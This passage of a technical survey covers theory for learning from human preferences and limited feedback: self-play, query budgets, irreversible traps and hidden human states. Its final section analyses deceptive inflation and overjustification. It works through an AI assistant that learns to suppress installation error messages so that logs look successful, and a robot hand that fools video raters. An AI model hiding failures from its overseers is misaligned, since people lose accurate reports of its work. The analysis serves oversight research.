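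Dudík and colleagues instead compare the learner with the one fixed policy that would have won most often against all the policies it played. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, choose the strongest opponent separately for each round. Without the penalty that they also include, their definition becomes

Game regret(K) = the sum over k = 1, …, K of [highest rate at which any policy beats πₖ] − ½.

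The table shows the regret per round under each definition, as a difference in win rates, for a robot that uses the same policy for both trips of a round.

| Robot's behaviour | Against the von Neumann winner | Against the best fixed policy | Against the best opponent in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the hallway | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Takes the three routes in turn | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Picks a route at random each time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

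Only the last definition requires the learner to play something close to the von Neumann winner in nearly every round. Low regret against the best fixed policy guarantees only that the average of the learner's policies is close to the winner. That is enough if the learner ends by picking one of its past policies at random, but each of those policies may lose 60% of the time to some other policy.

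Low game regret means that people would rarely prefer any one alternative much more than half the time, but they may still dislike what they get. If every available policy is bad, so is the von Neumann winner. In the robot's house, each person gets their favourite route on only a third of the trips.

### A game between two copies of the environment

Dudík and colleagues find the winner by letting two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. In each round, both copies choose an action, a person compares the results, and the preferred copy scores +1 while the other scores −1. The algorithm guarantees that each copy scores at most R less than any fixed policy would have scored against the same opponent. The two copies' scores sum to zero, so no fixed policy could have scored more than 2R in total against both. With A actions and N candidate policies, R is of order √(AK · log N)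 over K rounds.

This algorithm needs time and memory proportional to N, which is impractical for long episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways to assign an action to each pair of state and step.

Wang and colleagues therefore turn the search into a two-player Markov game. Each player acts in its own copy of the environment and can observe only that copy. Otherwise the second robot could watch the first one choose a door and then take the route that beats it, which no policy in the original environment can do. The first player's reward is the probability that people prefer its trajectory to the second player's. At an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy, both players use von Neumann winners.

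In the doubled process that Kausik and colleagues ruled out, a single learner controlled both copies. Two competing players avoid that process's failure because each tries to win.

The game is easiest to solve if people judge only the final state, for example how clean a kitchen is after the robot has finished. The second player's final state then determines how much reward the first player would get for each of its own final states. The first player therefore faces an ordinary decision process in which an adversary changes the rewards between episodes, and efficient algorithms exist for that problem. Each player runs one of these algorithms and receives a reward only at the end of each episode.

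An existing algorithm for tables of states and actions needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, and ε the duality gap. For a single policy, the gap is twice the amount by which its best opponent's win rate exceeds one half, so ε = 0.1 means that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, the bound at that gap is 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each episode also needs a human answer, whereas the Preference-to-Reward Interface can eventually run without new ones.

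If people care about the whole trajectory, such as whether the robot broke a plate while cleaning, the final state does not determine the reward. For this case, Wang and colleagues use an optimistic maximum-likelihood method for games with hidden information. The duality gap still shrinks as 1/√K, but the bound also depends on the eluder dimension of the class of possible preferences. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, there can be 10¹⁶ trajectories, and a class that allows any preference between any two has an eluder dimension far too large for the bound to be useful. The learner therefore has to know something about the form of people's preferences, such as which features matter. Wang and colleagues claim computational efficiency only for preferences about final states.

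### Self-play for language models

A language model's complete answer to a prompt can count as a single action, so the game has only one step. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, let a model compete with its own previous version. Their method, SPPO, approximates an update known as multiplicative weights:

πₖ₊₁(y) is proportional to πₖ(y) · exp(η · win rate of y against πₖ),

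where y is a response and η is the step size. The current model generates responses, and a smaller preference model estimates how often each would win. SPPO then trains the language model so that the logarithm of πₖ₊₁(y)/πₖ(y) is close to η times the win rate minus one half. Responses that win more than half the time become more likely.

For multiplicative weights, the standard guarantee concerns the average of all the policies. The last policy may not approach the winner at all. In the robot's house, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the winner to πₖ, a measure of how far apart they are, changes in each round by

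log[average over πₖ of exp(η · win rate)] − η/2.

This change can't be negative, because the exponential function is convex and the average win rate of πₖ against itself is one half. The divergence therefore increases unless the policy is already the winner. With η = 1, a policy that starts close to the winner favors one route after another, completing a loop in about 110 rounds, and each loop is about a fifth wider than the last.

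To use the average policy, a company would have to keep every version of its language model and pick one at random for each prompt. Wu and colleagues cite a method by Munos and colleagues (2023) whose last policy converges, but the proof assumes a table stores the probability of every response.

Wu and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts and a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4-Turbo, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion reached 38.8%. A win rate against one opponent can't show how close a model is to the von Neumann winner, because that depends on how the model does against its strongest opponent. The training preferences came from software, so they may not contain the cycles found in people's answers.

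### Logarithmic regret with a penalty

Lee and colleagues obtain much slower regret growth by adding a penalty to the game. They describe each response by d features and allow circular preferences. For example, suppose the three routes are equally spaced around a circle and the log-odds of each comparison are proportional to the sine of the angle between them. With the right scale, this gives exactly the 60% cycle.

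Both players receive a penalty of strength α, such as one for moving away from a reference model. The penalty must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

To see why the penalty helps, let e be the error in the estimated preferences and x be how far the learner's policy falls short of one half against its best opponent, including the penalties. A policy wins half its comparisons with itself under any estimate, so errors matter only as far as the opponent's policy differs from the learner's. This makes x at most about e times the distance between the two policies. The penalty limits this distance to about √(x/α). Together, these bounds give x ≤ e²/α. Since e² falls roughly as 1/k after k rounds, the losses over K rounds add up to a power of log K. Without the penalty, x is only known to be at most about e, and the losses add up to √K.

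The regret over K rounds is at most of order

d⁴(log K)²/(αC) or d²√(K/C), whichever is smaller,

omitting the curvature factor and, in the second bound, a logarithm. C measures how evenly an exploration policy covers the features, and it is at most 1/d. For d = 5, C = 1/5 and α = 1, the logarithmic bound falls below K/2 after roughly a million rounds.

Lee and colleagues compare their bound with one published in 2025 by another group, also led by an author named Wu. That bound doesn't require the exploration policy, but it applies only to Kullback–Leibler divergence penalties and contains a factor of e^(9/α), which is about 8,000 for α = 1 and 66 million for α = ½.

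The new bound counts regret from only one of the two policies played in each round and leaves out the losses of the other, which keeps exploring. This suits a laboratory that pays people to compare responses and releases only the better policy, but not a service that shows both responses to its users, who would keep receiving exploratory ones. The theorem also covers only one-step episodes, and it measures performance in the game with the penalty. The best policy in that game may lose more than half its comparisons without the penalty.

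### Whether the circles are real

Critics can object that circular preferences come from mixing different people's preferences, as in the robot's house. If the robot knew whom it was serving, it could take that person's favourite route. This policy would win 70% of comparisons with any fixed route, and the circularity would no longer matter. Dudík and colleagues allow for this by letting policies depend on context, such as information about the user.

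Context doesn't help if the learner can't tell people apart or if one trip has to serve all three, so some rule has to settle the disagreement. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2016) in support of the von Neumann winner, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. The result shows that this is the only rule that satisfies two consistency conditions, one of which requires that a policy chosen by two separate groups also be chosen when the groups merge. It doesn't settle the moral question of whether a lottery is a fair compromise.

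Circles can also come from chance. If people like three routes equally, the majority in each pair is random, with even odds. Two of the eight possible outcomes form a circle, so a quarter of small surveys would show one. A pair needs about 100 comparisons before a 60% win rate is two standard errors above one half.

This literature offers little evidence that a single person's preferences are circular. Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both rely on experiments that Tversky published in 1969. Wu and colleagues also cite Munos and colleagues, who found that models that predict comparisons directly are more accurate than Bradley–Terry reward models. Circular preferences could cause this difference, but so could a link function of the wrong shape.

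The case for the von Neumann winner doesn't depend on circular preferences being common. If a reward function explains the answers and transitions are deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest reward, so aiming for it doesn't make the final policy worse. The learner may need more answers, though, because it considers more possible preferences.

### How strongly people prefer

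With random transitions, the winner can differ greatly from the policy with the highest reward. Suppose the hallway earns 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the garden 1, 6 or 8, and the cellar 3, 5 or 7. A person who always prefers the higher reward picks the hallway over the garden, the garden over the cellar, and the cellar over the hallway, each in five of nine cases. These routes work like nontransitive dice, a known paradox that Dudík and colleagues cite. A reward function explains every answer about trajectories, yet the preferences between policies form a cycle.

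All three routes earn 5 on average. If the hallway's 9 becomes 90, its average rises to 32, but the hallway wins the same number of comparisons as before. The von Neumann winner still takes each route a third of the time and earns 14 on average, 18 less than it would by always taking the hallway.

One reply is that a reward learner couldn't find the better policy either if this person answered without error, because the answers would be the same in both cases. It could if the answers were noisy and the link function were known. The von Neumann winner can be found without knowing the link function, but it doesn't take the strength of preferences into account.

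The objection is most serious for rare disasters. A route that is slightly faster on 99% of trips but floods the kitchen on the other 1% wins 99% of comparisons between single trips, so it could be the von Neumann winner. Asking people to compare batches of 100 trips would change the answers, because about 63% of the batches for that route would include a flood.

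## When answers are costly or missing (from 2016)

A person who compares two batches of 100 trips must watch 200 trips to give one answer. Regret bounds don't count this work, and most of the bounds so far assume an answer in every round. With scores between −5 and 5, the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues becomes informative only after 125 million comparisons. By contrast, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, as Wu and Sun (2023) point out in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*.

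The learner therefore has a limited number of episodes and a limited number of answers. Theorists call the number of answers the query complexity. The Preference-to-Reward Interface keeps this number independent of the length of training, but its main theorem doesn't bound regret. Wu and Sun bound both regret and query complexity for the same algorithm.

### Asking only when unsure

In each round, the learner plays two policies and may ask a person to compare the two trajectories. Rewards and transitions are linear in d known features of the state and action.

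Earlier algorithms that learn from comparisons choose policies using a margin of uncertainty for whole trajectories. This margin doesn't split into a sum over steps, so the learner can't plan backwards from the last step, and finding the best pair of policies takes too long even in small tabular problems. Wu and Sun replace the margin with random noise, much as Efroni and colleagues used Thompson sampling when the learner sees only each episode's total reward. The learner draws reward weights at random around its maximum-likelihood estimate. These weights give each step its own reward, so standard planning works. The learner also adds noise to its estimates of future value to account for unknown transitions. The draw has a fixed chance of being optimistic in each round, which is enough to prove a regret bound.

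In each round, the learner compares its new policy with the one from the previous round. The previous policy's losses are therefore the new policy's losses shifted by one round, so the proof only has to bound one of the two sequences.

To decide whether to ask, the learner draws pairs of reward functions from the same random distribution and computes the average gap between their values for the reward difference between the two trajectories. It asks only if this average exceeds a threshold ε. With ε at 0.1, the robot doesn't ask if nearly all draws put the hallway trip between 0.55 and 0.65 ahead of the garden trip. It does ask if some draws put the cellar trip 0.3 ahead of the hallway trip and others put it 0.3 behind. It would also ask if the draws ranged from 0.5 ahead to 1.5 ahead, even though the same trip wins in every draw, because it needs to know the size of the difference to average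 over random outcomes.

Each answer about an uncertain pair reduces the uncertainty in that direction, so the disagreement can exceed ε in only about 1/ε² rounds. In the other rounds, the missing answer costs at most about ε. Wu and Sun's theorem gives dueling regret of order

ε√d · K + d³H^(5/2)γ√K + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³

with at most about d⁴γ⁴/ε² answers. Here γ² = κ + B², where κ is the curvature factor and B bounds the length of the reward weights.

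If the threshold is K^(−β), for some β between 0 and ½, the regret grows as K^(1−β) and the number of answers as K^(2β). The table shows the results for a million rounds, assuming that all other factors are 1 and that a person gives one answer per minute and works 40 hours a week.

| β | Regret | Average loss per round | Answers | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (asking in every round) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 8 years |
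| ⅓ | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 4 weeks |

At β = ⅓, the learner loses ten times as much and asks a hundredth as many questions. No algorithm can improve on these exponents in the worst case. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues (2023), which holds even for one-step episodes. This is because distinguishing two options whose values differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² answers, so keeping the loss per round at or below K^(−β) takes about K^(2β) answers.

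The other factors are large, however. For d = 5, B = 1 and H = 10, the bound on the number of answers is about 69,000/ε², or 6.9 million for ε = 0.1. The last term of the regret bound, which doesn't grow with K, is about 9 trillion. The theorem therefore establishes how regret and the number of answers trade off as K grows, but engineers can't use it to work out how many people to hire. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose. They also analyse a version for nonlinear reward functions, with the same trade-off in K, but its guarantee holds only on average over a known prior distribution of problems.

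### Asking in batches

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner collect many pairs of trajectories before asking about them all at once, so that several people can answer in parallel. The learner ends a batch when the information in its data would have grown by a fixed factor since the last update. With d = 5 and a factor of 2, it needs at most about 90 batches in a million rounds.

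It also doesn't have to query every pair in a batch. It repeatedly picks the pair that adds the most information, possibly the same pair more than once, and stops when the chosen queries provide as much information as querying each pair once would. This measure of information depends only on how much the features of the two trajectories differ. It doesn't account for the flat ends of the logistic curve, so it can favour lopsided comparisons whose answers reveal little.

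The regret is of order √(κd³K), so it grows with d as d^(3/2), whereas the leading term in Wu and Sun's bound grows as d³. For d = 5, this reduces the factor from 125 to about 11. The new bound also holds for any transition probabilities, provided that the learner has a routine that finds a nearly optimal policy for any given reward function. If this routine has to be trained in the real environment, the training episodes form a third budget, which the regret doesn't include.

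The lower bound still applies, so regret of order √K requires about K answers in the worst case. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The version that selected its questions performed best and used far fewer answers than the version that asked about every pair. Software generated the answers from the true reward and the assumed noise model, so the test can't show how well the method works with human answers.

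A variant of their algorithm ignores regret and explores purely to find a good policy. It centres its random reward weights on zero instead of on the current estimate, so it may play bad policies throughout, but the policy it finally returns falls short by only about √(κd³/K). Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could achieve both goals. For some bandit problems, *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) proves that none can. Finding a good action in as few trials as possible may require spending many of them on actions that are informative but earn little. (The "queries" in that proof are trials of actions, not questions to people.)

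### Paying to see the reward

Instead of keeping two budgets, one can put a price on each answer. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) do this in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which they first presented at a workshop in 2016. After choosing an action, the learner decides whether to pay a fee c to see its reward. The reward counts either way, and the regret becomes

Regret with fees = Regret(K) + c · (number of answers).

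The fee changes how fast regret grows. In an ordinary bandit problem, trying two nearly equal options loses little reward because the worse one is nearly as good. With a fee, every observation costs c, however close the options are. If two options differ by Δ, finding the better one costs about c/Δ² in fees, while always playing the worse one loses ΔK in reward. With c = 1 and K = 10,000, a gap of 0.1 justifies paying about 100 to avoid losing 1,000. For a gap of 0.02, the fees would be 2,500 and the lost reward only 200, so the learner should guess. The worst gap is (c/K)^(1/3), or about 0.046, where the fees and the lost reward are each about 464. Without a fee, regret would be of order √K, or about 100.

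In general, the total cost in this worst case is of order c^(1/3)K^(2/3). In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023), Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a lower order and give algorithms that achieve this one up to logarithmic factors. Wu and Sun's trade-off leads to the same rate. If each answer has a fixed cost, K^(1−β) and K^(2β) balance at β = ⅓, where both equal K^(2/3).

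Optimism doesn't help the learner decide when to ask to see the reward, because asking always yields c less than taking the same action without asking. Estimating the value of one more answer would make the learner stop asking too early, because a single answer rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many answers in a row it would take to change the learner's choice. In a simple bandit problem, a learner that has once decided not to ask should never ask again, since it has learned nothing new and has fewer rounds left in which to use an answer.

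With several states, it also matters where the learner asks about rewards. Every chess game starts from the same position, so the reward for that position doesn't affect which policy is best. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a long corridor that splits at the end, where only the rewards of the two final states are worth asking about. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) shows that if the paths split at the start, all the rewards along them matter. The learner can observe transitions without asking about rewards, so it may help to explore the environment first. Krueger and colleagues' methods for such problems are heuristics, and the K^(2/3) bounds cover only bandits.

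### When nobody is watching

Sometimes the learner can't get an answer because the supervisor has gone home or the camera covers only part of the house. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study a model that adds a second process, the monitor, to the environment. The monitor has its own states, actions and penalties, and it determines whether the learner sees the reward. For example, the robot may have to press a button to turn on a camera and then receive a penalty for every step the camera is on. Once the robot knows the rewards, its best policy is to turn the camera off.

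A missing reward is different from a reward of zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) also distinguishes missing rewards from sparse rewards, where the learner sees every reward but most are uninformative.

The learner has to assume that the task is the same whether or not anyone is watching. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing. If the learner averages the rewards it sees, the chance of seeing a reward also must not depend on how high it is. Suppose a hallway trip is worth 1 on half the days and 0.6 on the others, when the robot spills some tea. If the resident gives a score only after a spill, the visible average is 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the playroom, at 0.7, looks better.

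Some rewards may never be visible. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if no reward is ever visible. If only the cellar's rewards are hidden, the robot can still learn about the other routes, but it can't know whether the cellar is better. Kazemipour and colleagues have the learner assume the lowest possible reward there. The resulting policy is minimax-optimal, meaning it is the best policy for the worst case that fits the observations.

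This assumption makes exploration difficult. An optimistic learner would keep returning to the cellar because its uncertainty never shrinks, while a pessimistic one might not go there often enough to find out that the camera occasionally works. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the learner spend some episodes looking for rewards it has not yet seen and others earning reward. In the search episodes, the incentive to revisit a place falls each time the learner fails to see the reward there.

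They prove that the learner's policy is more than ε worse than the minimax-optimal one in at most about

SAH/(ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps. Here S and A count combinations of environment and monitor, H is the maximum episode length, γ is the discount factor and ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If the camera works 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as for a camera that always works. They also prove that a dependence on 1/ρ is unavoidable. For γ = 0.99, the discount term alone contributes a factor of 10 billion, and they don't use the theorem's settings in their experiments. Their algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 small test problems and matched it on the other five.

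The theorem counts steps with a bad policy rather than the value lost, and it compares the learner with the minimax-optimal policy, so it is not a regret bound. If the cellar is really worth 1, a robot that settles on the hallway loses 0.2 in every episode, and its regret against the truly best policy grows linearly.

### Actions that cannot be undone

So far, the learner could safely try everything because each episode started afresh. Suppose instead that the robot faces two unmarked doors. One leads to the living room, where it earns 1 per step. The other leads to stairs, and once the robot falls down them it earns 0 forever. If it picks the left door with probability q, it loses about qT over T steps in a house with the stairs on the left, and (1 − q)T in a house with the stairs on the right. One of these losses is at least T/2, so no algorithm has sublinear regret in both houses.

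*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state like the bottom of the stairs a trap. Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that somebody carries the robot back upstairs after each episode. Others take past mistakes as given and measure only whether the learner does as well as possible from its current state, so a robot at the bottom of the stairs counts as performing perfectly. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in this sense across a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

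### Letting an advisor act

Kosoy's solution lets the robot hand over single actions to an advisor. The robot then observes the advisor's action and the resulting state. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose an optimal action with probability above some ε in every state.

The robot starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the transitions and the advisor's behaviour. At regular intervals, it picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it still considers possible allows the advisor to take that action in that state. If so, the action is safe and the robot takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. If the advisor then opens the left door, the robot rules out every hypothesis under which the advisor never does so, including all those with stairs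 behind that door. It also discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

This signal differs from a judgement of reward. The robot already knows how much reward each state gives and needs help only because it doesn't know where its actions lead. When the advisor opens the hallway door, the robot learns that the hallway is safe, but not that it is better than the playroom, because the advisor may choose among safe routes almost at random. A comparison, by contrast, can show the robot which of two trips was better, but only after the robot has made both.

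Kosoy's setting has no episodes and discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step, which gives an effective horizon of T = 1/(1 − γ) steps. The regret grows as T^(3/4) and the number of delegations as T^(1/4). When T is one million, these are about 32,000 and 32 if all other factors are 1. But the regret bound also grows as N^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that lose about ten steps' reward, the bound becomes informative only when T reaches about 350 million, even without its unspecified constant. The robot must also know the horizon in advance.

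Always delegating wouldn't achieve this, because an advisor who acts at random satisfies Kosoy's conditions if no action is dangerous, and a robot that copied this advisor would have linear regret. The robot can therefore become much better than its advisor. However, the safety check relies on the advisor never making a fatal mistake. If the advisor took the stairs even once, the robot might conclude that the stairs are safe.

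### Help in unfamiliar situations

Assuming a finite list of hypotheses or states is very restrictive, since a robot in a real house never sees exactly the same scene twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that, in general, a learner either keeps asking its mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to be learned in settings where mistakes are harmless, both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help can go to zero. Regret in their paper concerns only the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

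Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to ordinary rewards in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their learner predicts what the mentor would do and looks for a similar state in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. It acts on its own if it finds one close enough, and otherwise asks and copies the mentor. The proof assumes that an action the mentor took in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state, with the possible loss of safety growing in proportion to the distance between them. Whether this assumption holds depends on how one describes the states. If the risk of cancer rose sharply once a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 mm, a description that treated spots of 3 and 3.1 mm as neighbours would violate it.

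Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T, but only slightly more slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a state. With n numbers, the exponent of T is (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Over a million steps, T raised to this power is about 32,000 for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10, so with n = 10 the robot might still ask for help in more than half of its steps.

The benchmark is also lower than Kosoy's, because Plaut and colleagues don't require the mentor to be optimal or perfectly safe. They define regret as the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the reward the learner earned. A robot that falls down the stairs therefore has zero regret if the mentor would have steered it down them at the same moment.

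## What the learner cannot see in the human, and the human cannot see in the behaviour (from 2024)

Most of the feedback models so far assume that a person who judges a trajectory has seen all of it, and that their mood doesn't affect the answer. Two papers from 2024 each drop one of these assumptions. Kausik and colleagues let the person's mood, attention or confidence change during an episode without the learner observing it, which makes learning slower, sometimes exponentially so. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues let the person see only part of what the learner did, which can leave the learner with the wrong policy no matter how many answers it gets.

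### Moods that change during an episode

In the model of Kausik and colleagues, the person has an internal state at every step, such as amusement, frustration or confidence that a text is heading towards a coherent answer. This state may depend on everything that has happened in the episode, including earlier internal states. The reward at each step depends on the environment's current state, the action and the person's internal state.

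The person gives feedback at p of the H steps. As in the earlier models, a link function determines the average answer. The learner observes states, actions and answers, but not the rewards or the internal states. Kausik and colleagues call these hidden quantities partially observed reward-states.

Many earlier models are special cases:

| Earlier model | Internal state | When the person gives feedback |
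|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | always the same | after every step |
| Chatterji and colleagues, Pacchiano and colleagues | the trajectory's score w · φ | once, at the end |
| Reward machines, which divide a task into stages | the stage reached so far | after steps that earn a reward |
| Process supervision, in which people mark the steps of a solution | the person's view of the solution so far | after intermediate steps |

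A good policy has to take into account the hidden mood, which the current state may not reveal. Suppose the robot reads a story aloud, and from the second step on the resident yawns with probability ½ at each step. The resident wants the robot to read until the first yawn and then stay silent, and gives a good label only if the robot gets every step right. If the resident isn't yawning at the third step, a robot that looks only at the current state and step doesn't know whether they yawned at the second. This situation comes up in half of all episodes, and whatever the robot does in it is wrong half the time. In an equivalent example, Kausik and colleagues prove that every such policy loses at least a quarter of the achievable reward, so its regret is at least K/4.

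Kausik and colleagues prove that the learner can replace the human's internal state with its probability distribution given the visible history without changing the value of any policy, so it doesn't have to find out how moods arise. For their regret bounds, they also assume that the visible history determines the internal state exactly. This assumption fits tiredness that follows a yawn, but not a bad mood after a poor night's sleep, which the learner can't see.

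A mood with no visible cause can bias the learner's reward estimates. If a trip has reward 3 when the resident is in a good mood and −1 otherwise, with equal probability, its average reward is 1. Under a logistic link, the resident calls the trip good 95% of the time in a good mood and 27% in a bad one, or 61% overall. A learner that doesn't know about the moods infers a reward of 0.45 from that 61%, instead of 1.

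The internal state also depends only on the current episode, so the model doesn't cover a person whose standards change from one episode to the next, as happened in the experiment with the virtual dog.

### The cost of treating the history as the state

A standard algorithm could handle moods by treating the whole history as the state. With S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and H = 5 steps, there are (SA)^H = 40⁵ possible histories, or about 100 million, and the algorithm would have to learn separately what happens after each one. Kausik and colleagues write this scaling as (SA)^Ω(H), where the exponent grows at least in proportion to H.

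Most of this work is unnecessary. The resident's reaction may depend on the history, but the robot's next position depends only on its current position and the door it opens. The learner can therefore combine the data from all visits to the same state to estimate the S²A = 400 transition probabilities, and use the history only to predict rewards.

With this approach, Kausik and colleagues obtain a bound of the same form as their bound for comparisons, extended to several answers per episode. The regret is of order

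[pS√(HA) + the sum of √(d_E · log N) over the p feedback steps] · √K,

where d_E is the eluder dimension of the possible reward functions at a feedback step and N is, roughly, their number. With one label per episode, the first term is about 45√K in the example. Replacing S by 100 million in the same formula would make it about 460 million times √K. If an episode is worth at most 1, the first figure becomes informative after 2,000 episodes and the second after 2 · 10¹⁷.

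For the good-or-bad labels of Chatterji and colleagues, the new bound also reduces the part that comes from unknown rewards. Ignoring the curvature factor, this part grows in proportion to d, the number of features, instead of d^(7/2). For d = 5, that is a factor of 5 instead of about 280.

The environment's Markov property prevents an exponential number of unknowns only in the transitions. If the resident could react differently to each of the 100 million histories, the rewards alone would have 100 million unknowns, and d_E would be just as large. The bound is useful if the reactions follow a simple pattern, such as a score based on a few known features.

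### The combination lock

In some problems, the reward functions have a huge eluder dimension but are still easy to learn. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock with H digits and A options for each. The lock clicks after a digit only if all digits so far are correct, and sometimes the click is too faint to hear. The internal state is the combination dialled so far. They regard the lock as a simplified version of tasks such as writing a proof with feedback on whether each step is correct.

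A lock with ten digits and four options for each has about a million combinations. But somebody who hears a click whenever a digit is correct needs at most 40 attempts, because they can find the first digit, keep it, and move on to the second. If they hear the click only half the time, they can try each option seven times before ruling it out. This takes at most 280 attempts, and the chance of rejecting the right option is below 1% for each digit.

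The bound above doesn't reflect this shortcut because it treats the rewards at each digit as a separate problem, and the eluder dimension for digit h is at least A^h. Kausik and colleagues therefore also analyse GOLF, an existing algorithm that estimates how much reward is still to come after each history and action. GOLF checks whether the estimates at consecutive steps are consistent. The mismatch between them, known as the Bellman error, links what the learner has learned about one digit to what it has learned about the next.

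Earlier analyses of GOLF still gave a dimension of at least A^H − 2 for the lock because they bounded the errors at each step separately. Kausik and colleagues count the possible surprises at a step only among estimates whose errors at all earlier steps are already small. This corresponds to working on the third digit only once the first two are known. The new dimension, d_new, is just A for the lock, and the regret is of order

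pH√(d_new · log N · K).

Here N is roughly the number of candidate estimates. If the ten-digit lock always clicks audibly and gives a reward of 1 for each click, this bound becomes informative after about 5,500 episodes. With the old dimension in the same formula, it would take 1.5 billion episodes. The new dimension isn't always smaller than the old one.

The improvement depends on the intermediate clicks. If the learner finds out only at the end whether the whole combination was right, every algorithm has regret of order at least √(A^H · K). Ren and Xie's lock, which also gives feedback only at the end, is hard for the same reason.

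In all these bounds, the quantity to maximise is the person's satisfaction. But a resident may be satisfied with a robot because it did well, or because they didn't notice that it broke a plate.

### What people believe about the part they didn't see

Lang and colleagues point out that reviewing everything an AI assistant does takes longer as its tasks become more complex, and that users don't see some of its work because it happens in the background. Even a short trajectory can mislead an observer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and people rewarded it because they thought it had succeeded.

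Lang and colleagues assume that the learner sees every state but the person sees only an observation, such as a video or a log file. From this observation, the person forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each trajectory that might have produced it. The trajectory's apparent reward is the average total reward under this belief. The person compares trajectories as in the Bradley–Terry model, but uses apparent rewards instead of true ones.

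A standard learner doesn't know this and treats the answers as comparisons of true reward. If each trajectory always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons reveal the apparent reward of every trajectory up to a constant. The learner therefore ends up with the policy that maximises apparent value, the average apparent reward of its trajectories, which may differ from the true value.

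For each trajectory, the person may overestimate or underestimate the total reward. Averaging these errors over the trajectories of a policy gives

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Lang and colleagues use the two averages to define two failures. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its apparent value and average overestimate are both higher than those of the truly best policy. It shows overjustification if its true value and average underestimate are both lower than those of the best policy, which means that the learner gives up reward to keep people from underestimating its work.

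They prove that the learner must commit at least one of the two failures if the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The learner's policy then has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so by the equation above, its average overestimate must be larger, its average underestimate must be smaller, or both.

The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. The learner maximises the reward it inferred from people's answers, as any learner in the earlier sections would.

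### A failure that leaves no trace

In the first example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. The person sees only the log and dislikes hidden failures slightly more than visible ones.

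If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers or may have hidden a failure. Suppose the person considers both equally likely. The total rewards are then as follows:

| What happened | What the log shows | True reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stopped after the drivers | drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installation succeeded | both installed | 11 | 11 |
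| CUDA installation failed, error shown | drivers installed, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installation failed, error hidden | drivers installed | −5 | −2 |

An assistant that shows errors has a true value of ½ · 11 + ½ · (−4) = 3.5, and its apparent value is the same. If it hides errors, its true value falls to 3 but its apparent value rises to 4.5. A standard learner therefore learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation with an average overestimate of 1.5. It loses 0.5 per episode compared with the best policy, so its regret is 5,000 after 10,000 episodes.

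The learner would show its errors if the person were suspicious enough to think a hidden failure more than 83% likely whenever the log didn't mention CUDA. Someone who knew that the assistant always attempts the installation and hides its failures would read such a log as a failure, and the apparent value of hiding would fall to its true value of 3. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, the apparent and true values are equal if the person knows both the environment and the learner's policy, and reasons perfectly about them. But a person can hardly know the policy of a learner that changes it in every episode.

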